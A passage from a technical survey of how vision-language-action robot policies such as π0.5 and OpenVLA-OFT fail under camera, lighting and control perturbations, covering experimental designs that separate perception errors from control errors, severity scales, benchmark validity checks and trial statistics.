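| VersaCamVLA | 53.4 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 53.4 |

In the main test, which mixed all these angles, π0.5 lost 16.00 points and VersaCamVLA lost 0.81. Across three tasks on a real robot, π0.5 fell from 42% to 13%, while VersaCamVLA rose from 53% to 58%, with 60 trials per score.

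VersaCamVLA has two advantages in this comparison. It receives the new camera positions, which π0.5 does not, and its encoder was trained on views from six scene cameras. The positions don't need to be exact, though. In a test with three input views, typical errors of 50 mm and 5° along each axis lowered success only from 52.6% to 50.4%.

The same work includes a good test of whether tolerance of new viewpoints carries over to new appearances. In ordinary scenes with three input views, VersaCamVLA scored 52.6% and π0.5 scored 35.9%. With randomised appearance and scenes, they scored 23.0% and 21.6%, a gap that could be due to chance. Better handling of camera changes therefore gave almost no protection against these other changes. In a separate ablation under the same randomised conditions, success rose from 20.9% to 29.5% when the encoder also learned to predict object regions and edges,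 which contain little colour or texture. Tolerance of new appearances seems to need its own training signal.

### Adapting with one demonstration

Li and colleagues use adaptation to investigate which part of a policy fails when the camera moves. They divide π0.5 into "spatial modeling", done by the visual encoder, and "physical modeling", done by the language model and the part that generates actions. They adapt only the visual side, using one demonstration per task recorded under the new visual conditions.

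Their smallest change adjusts the visual tokens F that leave the encoder:

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

Here γ and β are lists of 2,048 numbers each, and ⊙ multiplies them with the features one by one. The same 4,096 numbers apply to every token and image. A second version instead makes small adjustments to the layers inside the visual encoder. These are the success rates on LIBERO from new viewpoints:

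| Adaptation | Adjustable numbers | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5 |
| Visual tokens | 4,096 | 87.1 |
| Visual encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8 |
| Whole policy | 467 million | 90.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the fault lies mainly in spatial modelling, but their results support a weaker claim, that the frozen action part still works. A few thousand parameters can't contain a new manipulation skill, so the policy must still have had the skills it needed. Not every small addition helps, however. When Li and colleagues added learnable tokens to the input instead, average success over four kinds of visual change was 75.1%, below the 83.6% of the unadapted policy.

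However, a successful repair to the visual part doesn't prove that the fault was there. Suppose the camera's rotation has changed from R_old to R_new, but the action part still applies R_old. The correct movement is R_new·Δp_c. The action part could produce it by replacing R_old with R_new, but the visual part could also produce it by supplying R_old⁻¹·R_new·Δp_c, because R_old then cancels.

The main experiments don't include a version that adapts only the action part. If that version also reached 90% from the same demonstration, the evidence that the fault is visual would be much weaker.

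The demonstration also makes the task easier because it shows the scene from a new viewpoint along with the correct movements, and the starting positions in LIBERO vary little. The policies also kept a wrist camera, so changing the scale of the visual features might have made π0.5 rely less on the scene camera. That would raise success without correcting its view of the scene.

The conclusion is also limited to camera changes. Before adaptation, π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of episodes with changed light, 96.0% with new textures and 93.5% with image noise. Adapting the visual encoder raised these scores by at most about one percentage point, so the results are weak evidence of where failures under those shifts would arise.

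## Experiments that separate perception errors from control errors

A visual shift can make a robot fail in two ways. In a perception error, the policy misreads the altered image and chooses a wrong action. In a control error, a small mistake moves the arm off course and the policy fails to bring it back. A success rate doesn't distinguish between the two, and neither does a successful repair such as adapting the visual encoder, which can work in either case.

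Suppose an experimenter runs the same episode twice, with normal images and with shifted ones. Let s be the state at some step of the normal run and s′ the state at the same step of the shifted run. The difference between the two actions splits exactly into two parts:

π(δ(O(s′))) − π(O(s)) = [π(δ(O(s′))) − π(O(s′))] + [π(O(s′)) − π(O(s))]

The first bracket is the effect of the altered image in the robot's actual state. The second compares normal images of two different states, so it measures how the policy responds once the robot has drifted.

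Suppose the policy commands a movement of 10 mm to the left at step 40 of the normal run and 18 mm at step 40 of the shifted run. The experimenter then renders the shifted run's state at that step with the normal camera and lighting, and the policy commands 16 mm. Misreading the image accounts for 2 mm of the 8 mm difference between the runs. The other 6 mm is a response to the arm having drifted to the right, and may be the correction the task needs.

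### One state, two images

The cleanest test uses the same state twice, which makes the second bracket zero. The experimenter sets the simulator to a state, renders a normal image o and a shifted image δ(o), and measures the action deviation

D = ‖π(δ(o)) − π(o)‖

The arm has not moved between the two images, so earlier mistakes can't contribute to D. Policies such as π0.5 generate actions from random noise, so both predictions must start from the same noise, or D will include the policy's own randomness. For π0.5, Cui and colleagues found that this randomness alone changes the first action by about 0.019, compared with a typical action size of 0.33.

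*IronMan* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports a test of this kind, comparing the IronMan policy with a baseline that lacks its compression stage. IronMan takes features from a video-prediction model and compresses them heavily before choosing actions, to reduce irrelevant visual detail. The test used one task from each of the four LIBERO suites, with one fixed starting state per task. Each policy predicted 32 actions from the normal image and executed them without feedback. It then did the same for 40 altered images per task, ten each from the camera, lighting, background and sensor-noise changes in LIBERO-Plus. Across the two policies, this gave 320 altered runs, all with fixed random seeds.

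IronMan's actions had a lower median deviation than the baseline's under all four kinds of change, with large reductions for camera, lighting and noise and a smaller one for backgrounds. Success rates on LIBERO-Plus followed a similar pattern. IronMan's was higher than the baseline's by 14.6 percentage points under camera changes, 17.0 under sensor noise and 6.4 under lighting changes, but only 1.1 with new backgrounds. This suggests that smaller perception errors account for much of the improvement, though four categories are too few to establish a relationship.

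The test covers only four states, all at the start of an episode, when the arm is usually far from the object. A policy could perceive the scene accurately from there and still misjudge the last few centimetres before a grasp. Repeating the measurement at states throughout recorded demonstrations would show whether this happens.

D also leaves out the direction of the error. An error that always points left gives the same D as one that alternates between left and right, though the constant error does more harm, as the toy model of camera error showed. Averaging the signed differences as well as their sizes would distinguish the two. A small D can also be a bad sign. A policy that ignores its cameras has a D of zero, and a small D under a mask that completely hides the target suggests that the policy has memorised where the target usually is.

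### Training on same-state pairs

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* trains a policy on pairs of images of the same state. The method resets the simulator to states stored in the LIBERO demonstrations and renders each from the normal camera and from a changed one, which gives 338,575 pairs. The two images in a pair share the same instruction, arm readings and correct action. The wrist camera stays masked throughout, so the policy can't rely on an unaltered view.

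The policy is a version of π0.5. An added loss term penalises differences between the directions, or velocities, that it predicts from the two images as it turns noise into actions. These are the success rates in percent:

| Training | Normal camera | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Normal camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Same-state pairs | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Same-state pairs with the agreement term | 94.2 | 87.2 |
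| Agreement term applied to mismatched states | 50.8 | 25.8 |

The middle two versions learned from the same images and actions, so the 7.4-point gain under camera changes comes from the agreement term, which penalises disagreement between actions in the same state. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment directly changed how much disagreement was penalised. At least some of the remaining failures therefore came from perception errors.

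The last row shows that the pairs must match, but it isn't a neutral control, because training a policy to act similarly in different states would harm it under any camera.

The paper also proves that the squared distance between the two final actions is at most e^(2L) times the average squared velocity difference along the normal view's path, where L measures how sharply the predicted velocity changes as the action changes. Identical velocities along that path therefore guarantee identical actions. But the factor e^(2L) grows from about 7 at L = 1 to about 22,000 at L = 5, so the bound may be too loose to show how far the actions differ when the velocities don't quite match.

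Same-state pairs can also be collected on a real robot if several cameras take pictures at the same moment. Separate recordings from different camera positions can't provide these pairs because the arm and the objects are never in exactly the same places. With three synchronised cameras, the agreement term raised success from 48 to 67 out of 90 trials at new camera positions. It made almost no difference at the training positions, with 80 successes without the term and 79 with it.

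Agreement between the views used in training doesn't always extend to other views. In one version of the simulated experiment, the training pairs included a camera raised by 8° but none raised by 15°. At 15°, the policy trained with the agreement term did worse than the one trained without it.

### Faults that the camera cannot see

The opposite approach is to disturb the arm and leave the images alone, as three of the faults in LIBERO-RIG do. One rotates the commands by up to 25°, the fault that OFT-Plus's further training did not help with. Another makes the movements 5% to 50% too large or too small. The third runs the control loop at 5 to 100 commands per second instead of the usual 20. The first image of each episode is the same as it would be without the fault, and later images differ only because the arm has moved differently.

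These are the success rates in percent, averaged over the five levels of each fault:

| Policy | No fault | Commands rotated | Movements scaled | Control rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.1 | 93.2 | 84.6 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 78.1 | 87.6 | 41.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 67.3 | 91.0 | 66.1 |
| π0 | 91.9 | 65.2 | 88.1 | 77.5 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 55.7 |

Rotated commands hardly affect X-VLA, but it is among the policies most sensitive to a moved scene camera, averaging 29.5% success in that test. Cosmos Policy averaged 77.4% with a moved camera, but rotated commands lowered its success much more than X-VLA's. A policy can therefore be robust to one kind of problem and not the other, which a single robustness score would hide.

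That doesn't mean X-VLA is better at noticing and correcting mistakes, because it commands absolute hand positions. As Cui and colleagues point out, the controller keeps moving towards such a position even if the first movement goes the wrong way. It makes repeated corrections without a new image and, as in the toy model, these reach the target even when their direction is slightly wrong.

The other policies command relative movements, so the rotation affects every part of the path. If the last plan before a grasp covers 30 mm, a 10° rotation moves its endpoint by about 5 mm and a 25° rotation by about 13 mm. For the 60 mm wide object in the earlier example, only the 13 mm shift would exceed the gripper's margin. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 84% at 10° to 24% at 25°.

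### More time or more images

The control-rate test shows how to separate two causes of failure that arise from a single fault. At five commands per second, the arm has four times as long to carry out each command, so it moves much further than it would at the policy's usual rate. When Cui and colleagues replayed one chunk of eight actions from OpenVLA-OFT, the arm travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. The policy also receives a new image only every 1.6 seconds instead of every 0.4.

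Cui and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. They either gave the policy four times as long to finish the task, or kept the time limit and made it replan after fewer actions, so that new images arrived about as often as usual. The table gives success at five commands per second as a percentage of each policy's normal success:

| Setting | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 9.9 | 50.0 |
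| Four times as long to finish | 20.6 | 80.4 |
| New images about as often as usual | 80.3 | 89.0 |

More frequent images restored most of OpenVLA-OFT's success, even though each command still moved the arm much too far. The policy could use the images to correct the arm, but it didn't get them often enough. π0.5 already replanned more often, and extra time alone helped it much more.

Replanning more often would also be useful in a visual stress test. If it restores success under a shifted image, the policy can probably detect that the arm is off course and needs only more chances to correct it. If success stays low, each new image probably leads to the same mistake. More frequent replanning should help under rapid camera jitter but not under a constant camera offset.

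### The same noise in two places

Noise in the reported hand pose did little harm to most policies. For OpenVLA-OFT, Cui and colleagues also added the same noise to the motor controller's own estimate of the pose. These are the success rates on LIBERO-Spatial in percent, by the standard deviation of the position error:

| Where the error was added | 2 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
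| Report to the policy | 98.2 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 96.0 |
| Controller's own estimate | 99.0 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 47.0 |

A 20 mm error cut success from 96% to 47% when it reached the motors instead of the policy's input. The policy had kept its 97.0% success even with completely random reports of the arm's position, so it can probably find its arm in the camera images. But accurate images could not make up for large errors in the movement itself.

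Each score for the controller comes from 100 episodes, which is more than enough to detect a gap of 49 points. However, the conclusion applies only to one policy on one suite. X-VLA bases its commands on the position it reports, so an error in that position carries through to the motors.

### Is action noise really worse than image noise?

Guo and colleagues added noise to actions and to images and concluded that actions are the most fragile part of a VLA system. π0's success rate fell to 52.4% with action noise at 2.5% of the largest value allowed, and to zero at 5%. With Gaussian image noise at 27% of the brightness range, its success rate was 51.4%, so by this measure π0 tolerated about eleven times as much noise in images as in actions.

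But the percentages aren't comparable. Action values run from −1 to 1, so 2.5% of the range is 0.05, but most commands use only a small part of that range. If the noise is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, its typical size over the six movement values is 0.071, about a fifth of the typical action size of 0.33 that Cui and colleagues give for policies on the same benchmark.

When a network averages image noise over a patch of 14 × 14 pixels, a standard deviation of 70 on the 0 to 255 scale falls to 5, or from 27% of the range to about 2%. The action noise is closer to 20% than 2.5% when measured as a share of a typical command, so whether it ranks above or below the image noise depends on the choice of scale.

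The noise also enters at different points. A policy can learn to filter out noise in an image. When the experimenter adds noise after the policy has chosen its action, the policy can respond only once the arm has moved.

The pattern of an action error matters as well as its size. π0 succeeded in 23.0% of episodes when Guo and colleagues added a constant 0.03 to every action value, but in 91.2% when Cui and colleagues made movements 20% too large or too small. On a typical command, the two faults change the movement by similar amounts, about 0.073 and 0.066. The evaluations differ, but π0's success rates without the faults, 96.0% and 91.9%, are too close to explain the gap.

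The toy model of camera error could explain this. A scaling error causes smaller mistakes as the arm nears its target and the commands shrink, but a constant offset stays the same size. If the offset moves the arm by b in each plan and the policy corrects a fraction K of the perceived distance, the arm settles b/K away from the target. With K = 0.2, an offset of 2 mm per plan leaves the arm 10 mm from the target.

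Guo and colleagues' appendix reports that π0 scored 31.4% under Gaussian action noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 0.3 looks like a misprint, because the policy failed completely at 0.1 in the other test. A value of 0.03 would fit the other results much better.

A fairer comparison would match image shifts and action noise by how much they change the robot's commands. The experimenter would measure how much a shifted image changes the action in a fixed state, then add random noise of that size to the actions in runs with normal images. If the shifted image still lowered success more, its errors would be more harmful than random errors of the same size, perhaps because they consistently push the action in the same direction.

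### Recovery also depends on perception

The line between perception and control isn't sharp, because a policy that has drifted off course must read unfamiliar images before it can recover.

In one ablation, Guo and colleagues trained a version of π0 on altered images and instructions but not on action noise. Its success rate under a constant action offset rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, while training on action noise alone raised it to 44.9%. Better perception may therefore have helped the policy correct its movements. But success under Gaussian action noise rose by only 0.5 points, so the effect was not general.

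BYOVLA, a method that finds distracting regions of a camera image and paints over them, raised π0's average success by 4.0 points under visual changes but did not improve it under the other kinds of disturbance. The method changes only the policy's input images, so it can't teach the policy to recover.

### Where in the task the robot fails

Recording how far each episode got can help locate a failure without changing the robot. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *RoboCasa-Shift* for long simulated household tasks, such as washing lettuce or stacking bowls in a cabinet. They tested GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of one of the policies in the CamVLA trials, under changes in lighting, camera angle, blur and the robot's starting position.

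Each shifted episode had a normal counterpart with the same scene, starting state and random seed. To check that the policy could do the tasks, the experimenters first ran 20 normal trials of each and kept only the tasks with at least 12 successes, which left four of 16. They then ran each remaining task from 20 starting states under one normal condition and 12 shifted ones, for a total of 1,040 episodes.

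For each task, the simulator checks two or three subgoals in order and records the first one the robot doesn't reach. A completed subgoal stays completed, so if the robot puts a bowl in the cabinet and then knocks it out, the bowl still counts as placed.

Comparing matched episodes revealed changes that the averages did not show. Under one camera change, the overall success rate was the same as normal, but 8 of 80 episodes had a different outcome, so four successes must have become failures and four failures must have become successes. The camera change affected the robot's behaviour, but it helped as often as it hurt, much as a random disturbance would.

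Turning the camera by up to 6° and adding mild blur also lowered success, each by 18.8 percentage points, but the failures came at different stages. The first subgoal accounted for 19.0% of the new failures with the camera turn and 36.4% with blur. Blur might make it harder to find or grasp the first object, while a small camera turn might matter more in later steps.

The samples are too small to support that explanation, though. The percentages fit 4 of 21 failures and 8 of 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results also come from a single policy, because the two others that Wang and colleagues considered succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 normal trials.

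Even a clear difference between stages wouldn't show whether perception or control caused the failures. A robot can miss the first subgoal because it reached for the wrong place or because the object slipped from its fingers. An early perception error can also cause no failure until a later subgoal, as when a slightly crooked grasp makes a bowl fall during stacking.

Recording how each grasp fails would help separate perception errors from control errors. If the gripper closes neatly on empty air, always 3 cm to the same side of the target, the policy has probably misjudged the position. If it closes around the object and then drops it, control is the more likely cause. Trials in which the robot chooses between two objects give the clearest evidence. In the red-or-blue trials by Watanabe and colleagues, the robot often grasped the wrong ball successfully, so the error was in its choice of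 target rather than its movements.

### Looking for the target inside the network

Researchers can also examine a policy's internal features with a linear probe, a formula ŷ = Wh + b that estimates a quantity y, such as the target's position, from the features h. They fit W and b on some scenes and test the probe on others, without changing the policy.

For a visual shift, it helps to fit the probe twice. Suppose a probe fitted on normal images locates the target to within 5 mm, but is off by 40 mm when the camera moves. If a second probe, fitted on images from the moved camera, is accurate to 5 mm again, the features still contain the position, but in a different form from the one the rest of the policy learned to use. If the second probe also fails, the information may be missing, although a more complex probe might still find it.

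Mind-VLA would be a good subject for such a test because Ding and colleagues train it to predict the target's full shape, and its action module can read the features used for this prediction. If a probe could recover the shape of a partly hidden banana from Mind-VLA but not from the whole-scene control, that would show that the training had put the information into the network. It would not show that the information helps the robot grasp hidden bananas, because the training rewards features that contain the shape whether or not the action module uses them.

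*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* describes an experiment in which a policy received extra features, derived from the geometry network VGGT, that were meant to stay stable when the camera moves. Its success rate under camera changes was 15.3%, no better than the 16.8% of the policy trained only on the normal camera. The policy behaved much the same when the extra features came from a different scene or were constant, so it apparently ignored their content.

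Replacing features in this way tests whether a policy uses them, which a probe can't do, but the replacement has to be partial. If the researcher runs the policy on a shifted image and swaps in all the features that a layer computes from the normal image, everything after that layer will be the same as in the normal run, so the action will recover no matter where the fault lies before that layer. Swapping only the features for the target, or only those from one camera, gives a more specific result.

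### A two-by-two experiment

An experimenter can test whether a visual shift weakens a policy's ability to recover from movement errors by combining the shift with a disturbance to the arm's movements. The policy runs in all four combinations of normal or shifted images and normal or disturbed movements, with the same starting states and random seeds in each. Rotating the movement commands by 10° would be a suitable disturbance because it doesn't alter the image directly.

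Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ the rate with only the image shifted, s₀₁ the rate with only the movements disturbed, and s₁₁ the rate with both. The main effect of the image is its average cost over the two movement conditions:

[(s₀₀ − s₁₀) + (s₀₁ − s₁₁)]/2

The main effect of the disturbance is defined in the same way:

[(s₀₀ − s₀₁) + (s₁₀ − s₁₁)]/2

The interaction shows whether the two together do more harm than their separate losses would suggest:

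I = s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀

It is zero if the losses add up, and negative if the combination is worse than that. The table gives three **invented** results, with success in percent and effects in percentage points. Only the last condition differs between them:

| Invented result | No change | Image shifted | Movements disturbed | Both | Image effect | Disturbance effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
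| Losses add up | 96 | 70 | 80 | 54 | 26 | 16 | 0 |
| Each makes the other worse | 96 | 70 | 80 | 30 | 38 | 28 | −24 |
| Losses overlap | 96 | 70 | 80 | 66 | 20 | 10 | +12 |

In the middle row, for example, the image shift causes a drop of 96 − 70 = 26 points with normal movements and 80 − 30 = 50 points with disturbed ones. The average drop is 38 points, and the interaction is 30 − 70 − 80 + 96 = −24 points.

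If the loss from shifting the images and disturbing the movements together equals the sum of the losses from each alone, the policy corrects the disturbed movements about as well with shifted images as with normal ones. The failures under the image shift would then probably come from something the disturbance doesn't affect, such as choosing the wrong object.

A clearly negative interaction suggests that the policy needs accurate images to correct its arm and can no longer do so with the shifted ones. Testing the shift alone would underestimate the danger, because a real robot's movements are never perfect.

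Overlapping losses could mean that the same difficult episodes fail under either change, perhaps because they involve an awkward grasp that any error will spoil. Matching the episodes by starting state, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether this is the case.

The conclusion also depends on how the experimenter expects losses to combine. Under the proportional rule used earlier for pairs of shifts, the expected rate with both would be 70 × 80/96 = 58%. The 54% in the first row is slightly below that, even though the interaction is zero. The 30% in the middle row is far below either prediction, so its interpretation is the same under both rules.

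Severe changes can also create an interaction. If the shifted image alone lowers success to 5%, the disturbance can lower it by at most another 5 points, so the interaction will probably be positive whatever the mechanism. Both changes should be mild enough that the policy still succeeds often.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested a combination of rotated images and action noise, which is close to this design. Adding the noise reduced π0's success only slightly but removed most of OpenVLA's remaining successes, so a result for one policy may not hold for another.

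The main effects don't separate perception errors from control errors. Shifting only the image causes wrong actions that move the arm off course, so the resulting 26-point loss includes both kinds of error.

Comparing the policy's actions in states that the robot visits would help to show when the visual shift causes errors. After the runs, the experimenter renders states from the normal and the disturbed episodes, each with and without the shift, and measures D, the difference between the policy's actions on the two images. If D is small while the arm is on course but large after the disturbance has moved it, the shift mainly harms the policy's ability to infer from the image how to recover. If D is already large on course, the shift causes perception errors before the arm has anything to recover from.

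## Setting severity, checking validity and counting trials

Occlusion, jitter and colour changes have no common scale of severity, so an experimenter who wants to compare them has to decide what counts as equally strong. The experimenter also has to check that each perturbation leaves the task possible and appears in the policy's input as intended, and run enough trials to distinguish its effects from chance.

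### Pixel distance

One candidate scale is the relative change in pixel values,

d = ‖δ(o) − o‖/‖o‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. Xie and colleagues use it only for photometric shifts, but anyone can compute it for a mask or a moved image too.

It is a poor guide to harm. Take a plain grey table with pixel values of 0.5, in a 256 × 256 image, and a lighter bowl that fills a 40 × 40 block with values of 0.8. Halving the light lowers every pixel value by about 27%, so d = 0.27. Now shift the original image sideways by 77 pixels, or 30% of its width, and fill the gap with grey. The 1,600 pixels that the bowl used to cover and the 1,600 that it covers now each change by 0.3, which gives

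d = √(3,200 × 0.3²)/130 ≈ 0.13

The dimming is therefore twice as severe as the shift when measured by pixel distance. But π0 lost only about one point when Liu and colleagues halved the light in the RawVLA tests, while it succeeded in just 31% of episodes when Zhang and colleagues shifted its images by up to 30%. A 5-pixel shift has a d of only 0.05, even though it is enough to make a policy that looks up positions on the table miss its grasp.

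The distance also stops growing once the bowl has moved by its own width. A patterned tablecloth would raise the distance for every shift, although the pattern has nothing to do with the task.

### Share hidden and apparent displacement

For occlusion, the share of the target that is hidden is a much better measure of severity. But it doesn't account for which part is hidden, and a mug may be harder to grasp with its handle covered than with its base covered. It also describes only one camera's view at one moment. A bowl that is 80% hidden from the scene camera may be in full view of the wrist camera once the arm approaches.

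It is best to set the occlusion level from the first scene image, using fixed values such as 25%, 50% and 75%, and to record the occluded share in every camera throughout the episode. Fixed values keep the same meaning across suites, unlike the "light" and "heavy" labels in LIBERO-Occ.

Camera changes specified in degrees and millimetres are easy to reproduce, but the same angle can have different effects, so it helps to express each change as how far the target appears to move.

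A full description of camera jitter gives the standard deviation of the angle, how quickly the angle changes compared with the policy's planning interval, and whether the images are blurred.

To match jitter with camera displacement, the experimenter can draw angles for both from the same distribution, once per episode for displacement and once per frame for jitter. Any single frame is then equally likely to have a given error in either condition, so the conditions differ only in how often the error changes.

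### Real drift and equal losses

None of these scales puts a hidden bowl and a shaking camera on the same footing. Two others can, at a cost.

An operator could log how far the camera moves, how the colour of the light changes and how much of the target is hidden at the start of each task. The test would then use the median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of each as severity levels. A camera turn and an occlusion at the 90th percentile are equally unusual at that site, so using matched percentiles helps someone decide where to spend money. But the levels don't apply to other sites, and estimating the extremes requires long logs.

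Benchmarks generally lack drift measurements on which to base their severity levels. Cui and colleagues state that they don't claim the levels in LIBERO-RIG represent measured drift. Wang and colleagues set the levels in RoboCasa-Shift by inspecting rendered scenes, without running a policy.

The other option is to match the shifts by how much they harm a reference policy, for example by choosing an occlusion, a jitter and a tint that each lower its score by 12 points. This makes very different shifts comparable, but the matched severities depend heavily on the reference. In LIBERO-RIG, X-VLA loses 11 or 12 points when the scene camera turns by 2°, whereas π0.5 loses that much at 15°. The method also can't rank shifts for the reference policy, since it makes their effects equal. It is more useful for testing whether a second policy has different weaknesses.

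### Reporting the whole curve

Every severity scale has faults, so the safest course is to test several severities, state each in physical units, and report success at each one. Readers can then look up the results for the range that matters to them.

Cui and colleagues also use their curves to find the harshest level that each policy passes before its success first drops below 80%:

| Policy | Scene camera turned | Scene camera moved | Field of view changed | Wrist camera twisted |
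|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 15° | 10° | at least 18° | 4° |
| Cosmos Policy | 10° | 10° | 12° | 8° |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5° | 10° | 12° | 4° |
| π0 | 5° | 5° | 8° | 4° |
| X-VLA | 2° | less than 5° | 5° | 4° |

The tested levels are far apart, so "5°" in the first column means that the policy passed at 5° and failed at 10°.

Testing at a single severity level can be misleading. At level 3 of LIBERO-RIG, moving the scene camera looks clearly more harmful than turning it, but at level 5 the two are practically equal, with 30.6% and 30.7% success.

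Curves also help reveal noise. In RoboCasa-Shift, camera turns of up to 2°, 6° and 10° lowered success by 0, 18.8 and 13.8 points. The apparent recovery at 10° is a net difference of four episodes out of 80, which could easily be due to chance. The trend for blur was clear, with losses rising from 18.8 to 51.3 to 73.8 points.

### Can the robot still see the goal?

An object needed for the goal was essentially never visible in 2,017 of LIBERO-RIG's 40,000 camera episodes (the 5% mentioned earlier). To find these episodes, Cui and colleagues replayed one human demonstration per task under every altered camera direction. They used the simulator's labels to count each goal object's pixels in every tenth frame, and treated an object as visible if it covered at least 15 pixels.

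A combination of task, condition and direction was flagged if at least one goal object was visible in fewer than 5% of those frames. In 97% of the flagged combinations, the object didn't reach 15 pixels in any frame. Setting the threshold anywhere from 3% to 10% changed the status of at most 6 of the 315 flagged combinations.

Cui and colleagues keep the flagged episodes in the LIBERO-RIG scores and publish a separate list of them. Reporting success with and without such episodes is a good compromise, because failing to perceive an object that isn't in the image is not a fault in the policy.

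Success in these episodes is also hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues first took it as a sign of memorisation, but withdrew the claim because the unaltered wrist camera might have shown the object.

### Can the robot still do the task?

Cui and colleagues used compensated replay to check whether tasks were still possible with faults in the arm's movements. If the fault rotates every command by 10°, the experimenter rotates the recorded commands by −10° before sending them, so the two rotations cancel. A successful replay shows that a controller that knows about the fault can still do the task. These replays succeeded at 93% to 107% of the normal replay rate. Values above 100% are sampling noise, as there were only 20 replays per suite.

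In another replay test, they checked the changed control rates by replaying retimed demonstrations without feedback. The failures wrongly suggested that even mild conditions were unsolvable, when the real problem was that a blind replay can't correct itself. They replaced the test with a scripted controller that follows the demonstrated path and reads the arm's true position at every step.

Even this controller failed in 30 of the conditions and directions tested for control rate, robot base and table height. In 29 of them, at least one policy did reasonably well, so the task was possible. In the other one, four policies succeeded 20 times in total.

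An earlier version of the benchmark left out the conditions that failed the check, which biased the results. Excluding them raised four policies' scores by 0.7 to 1.6 points, with the largest gains for the less robust policies, and reversed the order of π0 and π0.5 for table height. Cui and colleagues now count every condition and publish the checks as extra information.

A successful replay shows that a task is possible, but the task may still be possible when the replay fails. For example, Li and colleagues' replay check in LIBERO-Occ removes scenes in which the recorded path hits the occluder, although some of those scenes may be solvable by reaching around it.

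### Did the shift reach the policy?

A shift applied in the simulator can fail to reach the network. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, crops each image to its centre, which may remove a mask near the edge. Saving the final image that enters the network at each planning step would show whether this happened.

A stress test can also change results when the policy never receives the perturbed input. NORA doesn't use the wrist camera, so moving that camera should change nothing. Its outcomes were identical at all five severities, but they differed from the normal run in 30 of 2,000 episodes, with a net gain of four successes. Cui and colleagues couldn't tell whether the altered code path or small numerical differences caused this, and they don't interpret effects of that size. An easy control for any stress test is to run the perturbation code with its severity set to zero.

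A policy's score without perturbation is worth checking first. In an early LIBERO-RIG run, X-VLA scored 26%, 1%, 57% and 3% on the four unperturbed suites. Cui and colleagues traced the low scores to their own conversion of X-VLA's commands from absolute to relative movements, and discarded the run.

### The same starting states in every condition

Some starting positions are harder than others, so each shifted episode should have a normal counterpart with the same start. Matching episode numbers don't guarantee this. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Islam, 2026) examined LeRobot, a widely used robot-learning library that can run several LIBERO simulations in parallel. When some episodes ended early, the next round used starting states 20, 5, 22 and 7 instead of the expected 4, 5, 6 and 7.

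In Islam's tests, which used scripted controllers rather than real policies, all 160 pairs matched when all the episodes in a job had the same length. A visual shift changes when episodes end, so it could easily trigger the same fault with real policies. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) describes a related fault in another version of LeRobot, whose evaluation loop skips a starting state after each success. The remedy is to log the starting state the simulator actually used and compare the logs before analysing the results.

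The policy's settings must also match. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* reports that π0.5's success rate on the LIBERO suites changed by 7.2 to 14.4 points depending on whether it executed 5 or 50 actions per plan.

The perturbations should also be fixed before the first run. LIBERO-RIG stores the values for all 107,000 episodes per policy in files with checksums, so every policy is tested with the same camera directions and nobody can redraw an unfavourable one.

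Only pairs of episodes with different outcomes are evidence of a change. With the camera turn of up to 6° in RoboCasa-Shift, 21 of 80 pairs went from success to failure and 6 from failure to success. If the turn had no effect, each of these 27 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and McNemar's exact test gives a probability of about 0.006 for a split at least this uneven.

### Tasks as the independent unit

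Fifty episodes of one task provide less evidence about a policy than fifty independent trials would, because their outcomes are correlated. A policy that has trouble with drawers, for example, will probably fail in many episodes of a drawer task.

Cui and colleagues report a success rate of 76.7% over 168,000 episodes at level 3. Treating every episode as independent gives a 95% interval of 76.5% to 76.9%. Treating each task as the independent unit gives an interval of 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide.

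Cui and colleagues computed the wider interval with a cluster bootstrap. For each suite, they drew ten tasks at random from the ten available, with replacement, so some could appear more than once and others not at all. They kept all the episodes of each drawn task, recalculated the success rate and repeated this 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Ten tasks per suite is few for this method, and they note that they haven't established how accurate the intervals are.

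Resampling whole tasks usually widens the interval much less for a difference between two conditions on the same tasks, because the difficulty of each task largely cancels out. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) compares two policies on 2,000 LIBERO starting states with three runs each. The difference was 0.47 points, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.82 when the resampling kept the tasks fixed and 0.07 to 0.98 when it drew whole tasks. The bootstrap has to use the same drawn tasks for both conditions for task difficulty to cancel out in this way.

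An ordinary McNemar test treats repeated runs from one starting state as independent, so its p-values could be too small. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) uses three pairs of runs per seed, so it resamples whole seeds to avoid this problem.

### Eight successes against four

Real-robot tests often have too few trials to measure reliably how much a disturbance lowers a policy's success rate. Before any robustness training, OpenVLA-OFT placed the cube in 8 of 10 trials on Xie and colleagues' robot, and in 4 of 10 under colour jitter. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for small samples, of 49% to 94% for the first result and 17% to 69% for the second. These intervals are wide and overlap, so the true size of the drop from 80% to 40% is uncertain.

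Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. There were 12 successes in 20 trials. If colour jitter made no difference, the probability that 8 or more of the 12 would fall in the normal condition is

(C(10,8)·C(10,4) + C(10,9)·C(10,3) + C(10,10)·C(10,2))/C(20,12) = 10,695/125,970 ≈ 0.085

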